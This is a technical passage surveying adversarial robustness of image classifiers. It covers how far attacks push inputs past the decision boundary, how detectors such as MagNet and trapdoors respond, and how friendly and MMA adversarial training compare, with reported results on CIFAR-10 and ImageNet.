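One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains, the more likely the winning class is under noise, the larger the radius that the method can certify. The linear example shows why. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both features moves the score with a standard deviation of 5σ. If an accepted input lies a distance d past the boundary, the share of noisy copies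 that are also accepted is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{5d}{5\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A defender who counts the copies can work back from p to d. With σ = 0.5, the smallest-change attack gets 50% of the votes, which certifies nothing, while the whole-budget attack gets 97.7%.

An attacker who wants a convincing certificate therefore has to push the input well inside the wrong class. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this with the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attack lowers the average loss for a wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that most copies get the same wrong label. It has no fixed L2 budget, but it penalises uneven changes, shifts in overall brightness or colour, and differences between the colour channels. The result looks like a soft shadow on the picture, even though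 the total change is large.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attacked images had larger radii on average than natural ones. Their results show this on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet only at the lowest noise level, where the difference was just 0.01. At the higher noise levels, the attacked ImageNet images had clearly smaller radii, so a defender could still learn something from the certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet to save computation, and a fuller search might have found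 larger radii.

Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that no image within the radius gets a different label, but the label itself is wrong. *Position* (2025) makes the same point in general terms. A certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and for an attacked image that input may be the untouched original. People often describe the radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the input itself is clean.

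*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around the altered image to measure how well an attack on a smoothed classifier has worked, on the grounds that a larger radius means the classifier is less likely to return to the correct class under noise.

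## Detectors that catch inputs pushed too far past the boundary

Pushing an input further past the boundary helps it pass checks for closeness to the boundary, but can expose it to other checks. The input may end up where ordinary data are rare, and a defender who models ordinary data can then flag it as unusual. The push may also follow a feature that the defender planted in the model as bait.

### A lower and an upper limit

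Suppose the defender in the linear example finds that most harmless inputs score between −4 and −1, and accepts only scores in that range. Moving the input (2, 1) a distance d straight towards the boundary gives it a score of 10 − 5d, so it passes if

$$-4\le 10-5d\le -1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 2.2\le d\le 2.8 .$$

The smallest-change attack stops at 2 with a score of 0 and fails. The whole-budget attack continues to 3, where the score is −5, and also fails. The early-stopped attack with coarse steps happens to end at 2.25 and passes.

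The interval from 2.2 to 2.8 applies only to changes in that direction. Changing only the second feature by 2.5 lowers the score to 0 and fails, while changing it by 3 lowers the score to −2 and passes. The interval also depends on the input's starting score. An input that scores 14 needs a straight change between 3 and 3.6, so no single size works for both inputs. But both pass with any margin between 1 and 4, so a Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 2.5 gets both through.

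To choose that margin deliberately, an attacker must know that the upper limit exists, roughly where both limits lie, and how the real detector scores the altered input. An attacker with a copy of the detector can estimate the limits from the scores of ordinary inputs, much as Pierazzi and colleagues used benign apps' scores to cap the margin of their Android attack. With only a surrogate, the attacker must also allow for differences between the surrogate's scores and the real detector's.

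An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell whether a rejected input had too little margin or too much. If they know the right direction, they can try changes of increasing size, but steps longer than 0.6 might skip the interval, and the detector flags every query that misses.

The upper limit also causes false alarms. The harmless input at (−1, −1) scores −7, so this check would reject it. Most proposed checks therefore use more than the score.

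### MagNet

Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, proposed a defence that repairs small changes and rejects large ones. It relies on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder that has seen only ordinary images reproduces such images closely but tends to make larger errors on others. MagNet's detector measures the reconstruction error

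$$E(x)=\|x-\mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p,$$

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the image if the error is too large. If the image passes, a second component, called the reformer, gives the classifier a reconstruction instead of the image itself. When the attacker has made only a small change, the reconstruction often removes it, and the classifier returns the right label.

For CIFAR-10, Meng added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction, as feature squeezing does with a smoothed image. A high margin would hide the difference here too, so MagNet first divides the raw scores by a constant, such as 10. If reconstruction lowers a two-class margin from 20 to 10, the divided margins are 2 and 1, and confidence drops from 88% to 73% instead of staying near 100%.

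Meng tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, and counted an attacked image as handled correctly if MagNet either rejected it or gave it the right label. On handwritten digits, MagNet handled more than 99% of the images correctly at every κ from 0 to 40. On CIFAR-10, the figure stayed above 80% at every κ from 0 to 100 but dipped in the middle of the range, which Meng calls a "window of opportunity" for the attacker. MagNet could easily repair images with a low κ and detect those with a high κ, but in between, the changes were becoming too large to repair and were not yet large enough to detect reliably.

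Fixed-budget attacks also show that a stronger attack on the classifier can be weaker against the whole system. Meng ran iterated gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Norm | Budget | Handled correctly without MagNet | Handled correctly with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| L2 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| L∞ | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| L∞ | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |

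Doubling the L2 budget fooled the undefended classifier more often, but the share of images that evaded MagNet fell from 23.7% to 16.7%. MagNet also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 90.6% to 86.8%.

Shan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared detectors on four datasets. MagNet caught 83% to 90% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ at its default of 0, and 95% to 100% of images from projected gradient descent. Its false alarm rate was between 4.7% and 7.9%. Feature squeezing mostly did the reverse, catching a smaller share of the projected gradient descent images than of the Carlini–Wagner images.

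MagNet did much worse when the attacker knew about it. Meng removed the detectors and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, with κ = 0, using gradients computed through the reformer. Accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images fell to 0.1% or less. Because the detectors were absent, this test doesn't show whether they would have caught the same images.

Meng trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each use. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the attacker had prepared the image on a different autoencoder. It fell to about 81% when attacker and defender each chose one at random, mostly because the attacker had a one-in-eight chance of choosing the same one. Meng's assumption that an attacker can't feasibly prepare an image that beats all eight is optimistic, since He and colleagues easily beat a classifier and its smoothed version at the same time. Shan and colleagues also cite a later study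 by Carlini and Wagner, which found that attacks designed for MagNet can defeat it.

### Far beyond the target class

An ordinary classifier assigns the classes probabilities that add up to 100%, even if the image fits none of them. A generative classifier estimates how likely the image is under each class and chooses the class with the highest likelihood. If the likelihood is low for every class, the defender can reject the image.

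Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained seven of these models on ImageNet. A weight β sets how strongly each model favours accurate classification over accurate modelling of the images. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 67.3% at β = 1 to 76.3% at infinite β, while a standard network reached 77.4%. The detector rejects an image if its estimated likelihood is unusually low or high compared with the training data.

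The researchers ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on 200 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. They set κ to 0.01, 1 or infinity. At infinity, the attack always gains from more margin. In some runs, they also moved the image's likelihood toward the median for training images to try to fool the detector. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from ordinary ones.

| β | κ = 1 | κ = 1, detector also attacked | Unlimited κ | Unlimited κ, detector also attacked |
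|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 75.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 36.1% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 65.3% | 40.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 72.8% | 52.8% | 72.7% | 60.2% |
| 32 | 78.9% | 66.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Infinite | 59.1% | 56.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With unlimited κ, detection was almost perfect for six of the seven models. The exception, at β = 16, is puzzling because the attack doesn't seem to have stopped unusually early. The average change it made to those images was between the averages for β = 8 and β = 32.

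Mackowiak and colleagues explain the general pattern by the way these models compute confidence. Each class has a centre in the model's internal representation, and the margin depends on how much closer the image is to the target's centre than to the others, measured in squared distance. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 4 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. At position x, the margin in favour of the second class is

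$$\tfrac12\left[x^2-(x-4)^2\right]=4x-8 .$$

The margin is 8 at the centre of the second class, where x = 4, and 32 at x = 10, but an example at x = 10 is about 66 million times less likely than one at the centre. An attack that maximises only the margin therefore keeps pushing inputs beyond the typical members of the target class.

An attacker with a realistic perturbation budget would rarely get that far. With unlimited κ, the average change for the β = 1 model was about 12 times as large as with κ = 1, and the noise was clearly visible. Raising κ from 0.01 to 1 changed the AUROC by less than 3 percentage points. The experiment tested no values between 1 and infinity, so it shows that an attacker can have too much margin but doesn't identify the value of κ at which this happens.

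The attack on the detector worked much better when κ was 1. It pushed the AUROC below 50% for three models, so the attacked images looked more typical than ordinary ones. With unlimited κ, the same attack made almost no difference for most models. An attacker usually can't make an image look typical while seeking the largest possible margin, but can still do so by accepting a modest one.

### Weaknesses planted as bait

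Shan and colleagues' own detector relies on a planted pattern, called a trapdoor, rather than on how unusual an image is. The defender adds this faint pattern, such as a small square of random noise, to some training images and labels them as the class being protected. The network learns to treat the pattern as a sign of that class. An attack that searches for an easy route into the class tends to find the trapdoor, because a small change toward the pattern greatly raises the network's score for the class.

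The altered image produces activity inside the network similar to what the trapdoor pattern causes, even if the pattern isn't visible in the image. The defender records the average activity that the trapdoor causes in a late layer and flags any input whose activity there points in nearly the same direction. With a trapdoor for every class, this method caught at least 94% of images from each of six attacks on all four datasets, at a 5% false alarm rate. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point.

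Raising κ didn't help the attacker evade this check, although a high κ had defeated LID. Shan and colleagues report that detection stayed between 97% and 100% as κ rose from 0 to 100, and reached 100% once κ exceeded 80. In their main comparison, detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack at the default κ of 0 was slightly lower, at 94% to 99%.

According to Shan and colleagues, an attack optimized for a high margin is less likely to exploit a minor weakness and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that the trapdoor provides. Stopping early also helps little, because most attacks have already taken that shortcut by the time they cross the boundary. The researchers also tried an attack that had to change the input by at least a certain amount, hoping to bypass the trapdoors, but found it largely ineffective.

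When an attacker trained a surrogate on the protected network's answers to queries, the surrogate learned the trapdoors too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the images made on it. A version of the network without trapdoors avoided this problem, but at most 3% of the images made on it reached their target class on the protected network, because planting the trapdoors had changed the network so much.

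After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence with stronger attacks. In one, the attacker knows the activity pattern the detector looks for and searches for an evasive image with a different pattern. This attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time on digits. In a second, the attacker has no inside knowledge and estimates the pattern from the images that ordinary attacks produce. Shan and colleagues concede that both attacks effectively break the basic version of their defence.

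Shan and colleagues then made the detector compare only a random 5% of the neurons, which the defender can change at any time. This reduced the first attack's success rate to about 40%. Combining it with several trapdoors per class brought the second attack's success rate below 40%. They call these results preliminary, and an attack that works about 40% of the time is still a serious threat. The attacks defeated the trapdoors by avoiding the planted direction, which neither a larger nor a smaller margin had achieved.

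### Checking for too little and too much stability

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to catch attackers on both sides of the safe interval. They started from two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes an image's label, but a gradient attack can usually change it in a few steps. This is because the regions with wrong labels are close to the image but lie in only a few directions, so random noise seldom reaches them.

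The first part of their test works like feature squeezing, but adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of simplifying it. It rejects the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much. The second part runs two gradient attacks on the image, one toward a randomly chosen class and one toward any other class, and counts the steps each needs to change the label. It rejects the image if either count is too high. Counter-attack detection instead treats an image as suspicious when its label is easy to change.

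An image just across the boundary is likely to fail the noise test. An attacker can push it further past the boundary until noise no longer affects it, but reaching another class then takes more steps than it would from a natural image. Yu and colleagues saw this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs when an attack optimised the images for stability under noise. After about 100 attack steps, the images began to look normal on the noise test, but at almost the same point the number of steps needed to reach another class began to look unusually high.

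They then designed an attack to pass both parts. They gave it an L∞ budget of about 25 gray levels, which often left visible distortion, and varied its step size. The table shows detection rates for the version that used cross-entropy. Each test on its own, and the two combined, wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images.

| Attack's learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps to a random class alone | Combined test |
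|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

When the attack got better at passing one test, it got worse at passing the other. The lowest combined detection rate for any attack tested was 49%, though a detector that flagged images at random would catch 20%. Feature squeezing caught almost none of the images from attacks designed against it. With false alarms limited to 10%, the lowest combined detection rate was 26%. Checking an ordinary image took about five seconds, mostly to run the gradient attacks.

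The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the worst result was 37% at a 20% false alarm rate. Yu and colleagues say its assumptions don't hold there, because the classifier tolerated much less noise and natural images lay comparatively far from the boundary. They recommend the method only where natural images have both properties it relies on.

A larger budget sometimes helped the attacker even against a test designed to catch inputs far past the boundary. Yu and colleagues evaluated such a test on ImageNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector, comparing budgets of about 8 and 25 gray levels at a 5% false alarm rate. With the larger budget, detection fell from 97.6% to 89.6% for an attack using cross-entropy, and from 98.1% to 57.0% for one using a logit-margin loss.

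Yu and colleagues describe their two criteria as mutually exclusive for an attacker, but natural images usually satisfy both, so the conflict can't be absolute. An attacker needs an altered image that, like a natural member of the wrong class, is stable under noise but only a few steps from other classes. In the linear example, this corresponds to a change of between 2.2 and 2.8. Their experiment showed that one family of attacks often failed to find such images, which doesn't rule out that a better attack could.

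Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them. The thirteen included this one, the noise check by Roth and colleagues, and a generative classifier from another team. Almost all the original papers had already tested their defence against an attacker who knew how it worked, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger and consistently simpler attacks using only well-known techniques.

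They found that many evaluations had given the attack a poor objective, so that even a perfect optimiser could have reached the best possible value without producing an image that evaded the defence. They list the two-sided test as one of the defences evaluated this way. Yu and colleagues' attack minimised a weighted sum of penalties for its different aims. An image can score well on such a sum by passing one test by a wide margin while narrowly failing another, but to evade the defence it must pass both, by any margin.

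Tramèr and colleagues also report that attacks can evade many detectors by making an altered image resemble a natural image of another class in one of the network's inner layers. This is close to Biggio and colleagues' mimicry term. An attacker who imitates a natural example doesn't have to work out the right margin, because the example already has a normal one.

The 49% detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the two-sided test's performance against an attacker who has studied it. Tramèr and colleagues claim that a convincing case for the ideas behind the defences needs a stronger attack, not that the ideas are worthless. The trade-off that Yu and colleagues measured still matters for attackers who don't know about the test, which can catch them if they stop too soon or go too far.

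## Adversarial training with barely evasive and strongly evasive examples

Adversarial training can make the classifier itself harder to evade, instead of adding a separate check. The defender trains the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels, and has to decide whether to push each input just past the boundary or as far as the perturbation budget allows.

### Training on the worst permitted input

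The standard form, which Mądry and colleagues set out in 2017, is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and yᵢ for the correct label of input xᵢ. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually projected gradient descent, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack returns. The defender repeats both for every batch, so the attack always targets the current model. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

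The inner attack continues after the first misclassification because it maximizes the loss, which usually peaks well past the boundary. Training uses this worst case because the loss on every other permitted version of the input is no higher. A two-class detector decides correctly when its cross-entropy loss is below log 2, about 0.69, so if the highest loss within the budget is below that, the detector classifies every permitted version correctly. A low loss on one barely evasive input doesn't show that the loss is low on the others. In practice the attack may miss the highest loss, so a low loss on the input it finds suggests, but does not guarantee, that the detector is correct on all of them.

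The linear example shows what the extra distance adds. With the threshold fixed at 0, the distance from a flagged input x to the boundary is d = w·x/‖w‖. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w d=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\left(x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w\right)=\frac{x^*}{\|w\|},$$

where x* is the nearest boundary point, here (0.8, −0.6). Moving the weights in the direction of x* therefore increases the distance fastest. A training step on a flagged input adds a multiple of that input to the weights, so training on x* does exactly this.

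The whole-budget input, (0.2, −1.4), is x* moved one more unit against the weights. Training on it adds a multiple of x* to the weights, as training on x* does, but also shortens them. Shortening alone shrinks every score without moving the boundary. The step is about twice as strong as for x*, because the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.99 at a score of −5. For this single input, the strongly evasive example contains the same information about the boundary as the barely evasive one.

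### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that the worst permitted input is often too hard to learn from. Their method, friendly adversarial training, replaces the inner maximisation with

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x',y)-\min_k L(x',k)\ge\rho .$$

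The condition requires the loss for some wrong class k to be at least ρ lower than the loss for the correct class y. With cross-entropy, the difference between two classes' losses equals the difference between their raw scores, so ρ is a margin, like κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Among the inputs that meet the condition, the method chooses the one with the lowest loss for y. If the attack finds no misclassified input within the budget, training uses a correctly classified one with a high loss for y, as the standard method would.

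Zhang and colleagues approximate this by running projected gradient descent for at most K steps and stopping τ steps after the first error. If the first error comes at step t₁, the attack stops at step

$$\min(t_1+\tau,\ K).$$

Setting τ to 0 stops the attack at the first evasion, and setting it to K gives standard adversarial training. In the linear example with steps of 0.75, τ = 0 gives the early-stopped input, and τ = 1 is already enough to give the input that uses the full budget.

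Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ. But that product is a distance in pixel values, while ρ is a difference in loss, and the relation between them depends on how steeply the score changes with the pixel values. Each step also changed a pixel by about 1.8 gray levels, more than a fifth of the usual budget of 8, so an image that first evaded at the third step could reach the edge of the budget two steps later.

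In the main comparison with standard training, Zhang and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 1 and then to 2 as training went on. The training examples were therefore barely evasive at first, but many were probably well past the boundary by the end. The researchers present this as a curriculum, in which the model learns from easy examples before hard ones.

As τ rose from 0 to 10, accuracy on ordinary images fell, while accuracy under attack rose at first and levelled off beyond about τ = 2. Part of that plateau may occur because an attack with steps this large soon runs out of budget.

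Stopping early also reduces computation. Standard training with K = 10 needs ten backward passes per image to prepare the attack. Friendly training needed fewer, especially with a small τ, but the saving shrank during training because the model became harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues plot the average number of passes but give no overall figure for the time saved.

They also argue from theory that the lowest loss among an input's misclassified versions gives a tighter upper bound on adversarial risk than the highest loss does. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that some permitted change can get misclassified, so a training loss only needs to be large enough on one misclassified version of each such input to bound it from above. But a tighter bound on the current model's risk doesn't show that training will produce a more robust model, because correcting the mildest error can leave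 worse ones within the budget.

### When strong attacks mix the classes

Zhang and colleagues stop attacks early mainly because strong attacks can push inputs of one class in among those of another, which they call cross-over mixture. To show this, they trained a small network on ordinary pictures of birds and deer, attacked the pictures, and plotted the activity in the network's later layers. The two classes were clearly separate before the attack and heavily mixed after the full 20 steps. When the attack stopped at the first error, they mixed much less.

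The plots alone are weak evidence of harm. The network bases its decision on those layers, so an image it assigns to the wrong class by a large margin will naturally resemble that class in them. Whether this hurts training depends on whether any model could meet all the training requirements at once.

In the linear example, the harmless input (−1, −1) is about 3.61 units from the flagged input (2, 1). If the defender allows each input to change by up to 3 units, the two permitted regions overlap, so no detector can flag everything in one and accept everything in the other. On the current detector, the flagged input scores −5 after the attack and the harmless one scores 8, so the detector accepts the first and flags the second. With the threshold at 0, the average worst-case loss is lowest when both weights are zero, which gives every input the same score.

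The regions overlap only if the budget exceeds half the distance between the inputs, about 1.80. Stopping both attacks at the boundary prevents the swap and removes the budget of 3 as a training requirement, but it doesn't make that budget achievable.

Attackers rarely want a detector to flag harmless inputs, so the defender may need to attack only the flagged class during training. A budget of 3 is then achievable here, because the harmless input stays 3.61 units away.

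Training with larger budgets gave better evidence that mixing matters. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with budgets from about 8 to 38 gray levels and tested it at 8. With standard training, accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the training budget passed about 15 gray levels. Friendly training remained usable at larger budgets, though with τ = 3 its accuracy also declined beyond about 23. Both methods did badly against an attack using a logit-margin loss once the training budget passed about 19.

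### Accuracy in the original tests

Zhang and colleagues also applied early stopping to two variants of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's predictions for the original and attacked images differ. MART gives such a penalty more weight for images the model classifies poorly.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for wide residual networks, with 32 layers in the standard comparison and 34 in the others. Both test attacks had an L∞ budget of about 8 gray levels. One was projected gradient descent with 20 steps, and the other used a logit-margin loss with 30 steps.

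| Training method | Ordinary images | 20-step attack | Logit-margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, training budget 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, training budget 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, training budget 8 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, training budget 16 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
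| MART | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| Friendly MART, training budget 8 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| Friendly MART, training budget 16 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy on ordinary images. Their figures support this when the comparison is with standard training. With TRADES and MART, however, early stopping at a training budget of 8 reduced robustness somewhat. Friendly MART was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than MART on ordinary images but 1.4 points less accurate under the logit-margin attack. Doubling the training budget recovered some of the robustness but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

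The standard result came from an earlier paper, so the two models may have differed in more than the stopping rule. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) show in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slightly different weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points.

### The same idea under a stronger test

Pang and colleagues retested early stopping with the other training settings held fixed. They used a training budget of 8 gray levels and tried three schedules for raising τ. They ran a 10-step gradient attack and AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four different attacks in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause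 training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | 10-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | Standard | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 18 layers | Early-stopped, three schedules | 85.67–86.56% | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% |
| 34 layers, wide | Standard | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 34 layers, wide | Early-stopped, three schedules | 88.25–88.81% | 55.49–56.41% | 49.44–50.19% |

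Early stopping still raised accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 4 percentage points, but it lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 3 points, contradicting the claim that it did not reduce robustness. Most of this loss had not shown up under the 10-step attack. The pattern was the same for all three schedules on both networks, although Pang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

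The same experiments cast some doubt on the value of an easy start by itself. At a budget of 8, phasing in the training budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 passes through the data left accuracy almost unchanged, both on ordinary images and under AutoAttack. Continuing to stop attacks early did change the results.

The model that Zhang and colleagues released did better in *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking based on AutoAttack. It reached 53.51% accuracy under attack and 84.52% on ordinary images, compared with 53.08% and 84.92% for TRADES. Its accuracy on ordinary images suggests that it is the friendly TRADES version with a training budget of 16, which had kept its robustness but lost its gain on ordinary images. A similar early-stopping method, developed independently by another team, scored 50.72% and 86.84%, making it slightly less robust but slightly more accurate on ordinary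 images than the standard 34-layer model of Pang and colleagues.

### MMA training

Friendly training stops at the first success on the attack's path, which may be far from the nearest boundary point. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, instead look for the shortest successful change to each training input. The length of this change is the input's distance to the boundary in input space. They call it the margin, hence the name max-margin adversarial (MMA) training.

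For every correctly classified input, the method tries to increase this distance d until it reaches a chosen limit. Misclassified inputs get ordinary training. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}+\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L_\theta(x_j,y_j),$$

where β balances the two groups. Inputs already farther than d_max from the boundary add nothing to the first sum, so the training concentrates on those that are easier to attack.

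In a network, d depends on the position of the model's boundary, which has no simple formula. Ding and colleagues prove that the defender can increase d without one. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the change in parameters that increases d fastest is the one that lowers the loss fastest at the shortest successful change to the input. A weaker version of the result covers ReLU networks. This extends the linear calculation above, where training on x* moved the weights in the best direction.

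In practice, the attack estimates the shortest change. It runs projected gradient descent with a starting budget, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the decision changes. The estimated distance for each input becomes its starting budget in the next round.

Ding and colleagues also smooth the logit-margin loss because its gradient was unstable. With more than two classes, the smoothed loss reaches zero at or before the true boundary, so some training examples may fall just short of evading.

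Training only on these boundary examples caused another problem. The loss changed so little around each image that the gradient attack used to generate the examples became worse at finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore gave one third of the weight to the loss on ordinary images and two thirds to the loss on boundary examples, which made the loss steeper again.

### Budgets smaller and larger than the distance

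Ding and colleagues use the same distance to explain the effect of a fixed budget. Suppose a training update lowers the highest logit-margin loss within ε, and let d be the input's distance to the boundary before the update.

If the permitted change ε equals the distance d to the boundary, the worst permitted input lies on the boundary, and lowering the loss there cannot reduce d. If ε is smaller than d, the model still classifies the worst permitted input correctly. After the update, the attacker needs a larger change to reach the old maximum loss and at least that large a change to reach the boundary, so the update has raised a lower bound on d. If ε is larger than d, the old maximum lies past the boundary. Reaching that loss also takes a larger change after the update, but the size of that change is only an upper bound on d, so the boundary may have moved closer.

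In the linear example, the distance d is 2. With a budget of 1, the attacker can lower the score from 10 to 5. If an update raises that lowest score to 6, the attacker needs a change larger than 1 to reach 5, and a larger one to reach the boundary at 0. The distance may still fall, say from 2 to 1.9, but it must remain above the budget.

With a budget of 3, the lowest score is −5. Suppose an update changes the weights so that the original input scores 4 and each unit of distance lowers the score by 8/3. The lowest score rises to −4, which improves the worst-case loss, but the boundary is now only 1.5 units from the original input.

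This suggests starting with a small budget and enlarging it as the distances grow. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising the budget steadily over the first 50 rounds. The table also includes MMA training and a published TRADES model. A test image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all 320 projected-gradient attacks, including attacks prepared on the other models.

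| Training method | Ordinary images | Test budget 8 | Test budget 16 | Test budget 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, budget 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Standard, budget 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| Standard, budget 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Standard, budget raised to 24 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |
| MMA, limit 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
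| MMA, limit 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

Standard training at a budget of 24 reached only about 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes and is much like the linear detector that scores every input the same. Training worked when the budget was raised gradually, so the failure wasn't only due to an impossible target. Pang and colleagues found that raising the budget gradually didn't help at a budget of 8, where standard training already worked.

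MMA training was much less sensitive to its setting. Even with a limit of 32, it kept 84% accuracy on ordinary images, because the attack didn't have to use the full budget on inputs that couldn't reach the limit. Standard training at 16 was more robust against large changes but lost over 15 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. TRADES did better than MMA at a budget of 8 and slightly worse at 16.

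In separate L2 experiments, Ding and colleagues also tracked how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary. At the end of standard training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were less than 0.05 from the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Standard training had moved some easy images more than 2.5 from the boundary but left many hard ones very close to it. This fits the theory, which doesn't guarantee that training with a budget of 2.5 will move an image farther from the boundary if it starts much closer than that.

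AutoAttack weakened the L∞ result. Croce and Hein found that the MMA model with a limit of 32 had a robust accuracy of 41.44% at a budget of 8, instead of 47.18%. Mądry and colleagues' standard model fell less, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and ended up ahead of the MMA model, though it was also a larger network. The MMA model's accuracy was 50.12% under an attack that used only cross-entropy, but 41.74% under one that used a logit-based loss and targeted specific wrong classes. The standard model's accuracy under the same two attacks was 44.75% and 44.28%.

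Friendly training also looked better under a cross-entropy attack than under AutoAttack. Two methods are too few to show that training on barely evasive examples generally causes this gap, but a defender who trains on such examples should be wary of testing only with a cross-entropy attack.

Under L2, the MMA result barely changed, falling from 66.18% to 66.09% at a budget of 0.5. MMA still had no clear advantage, since an 18-layer network with standard adversarial training reached 67.68% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary images.

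RobustBench also reports that MMA and another distance-maximising model were overconfident, whereas most L2-trained robust models were underconfident. In the linear example, training on whole-budget examples shrinks the scores but training on boundary examples doesn't, which may explain the difference.

### Do boundary points teach a model most?

An intuitive argument for training on barely evasive examples is that only points near the boundary show where to move it. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analyse a simple setting in which this idea can be examined. A linear classifier has to separate two classes, and some linear classifier can do so with every training input at least γ from the boundary. In each round, the attack makes the worst L2 change of size α to the training inputs, where α is smaller than γ. The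 goal is a classifier that keeps every original input at least α from the boundary.

The result depends heavily on how the model learns from the attacked inputs. If the defender may pick any classifier that correctly separates all the original and attacked inputs so far, then in the worst case the smallest distance stays below a chosen value for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. This is because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart from one another, and each attacked input may rule out only classifiers close to the current one. A model can therefore classify a large collection of strong attacks perfectly and still have a boundary that is too close.

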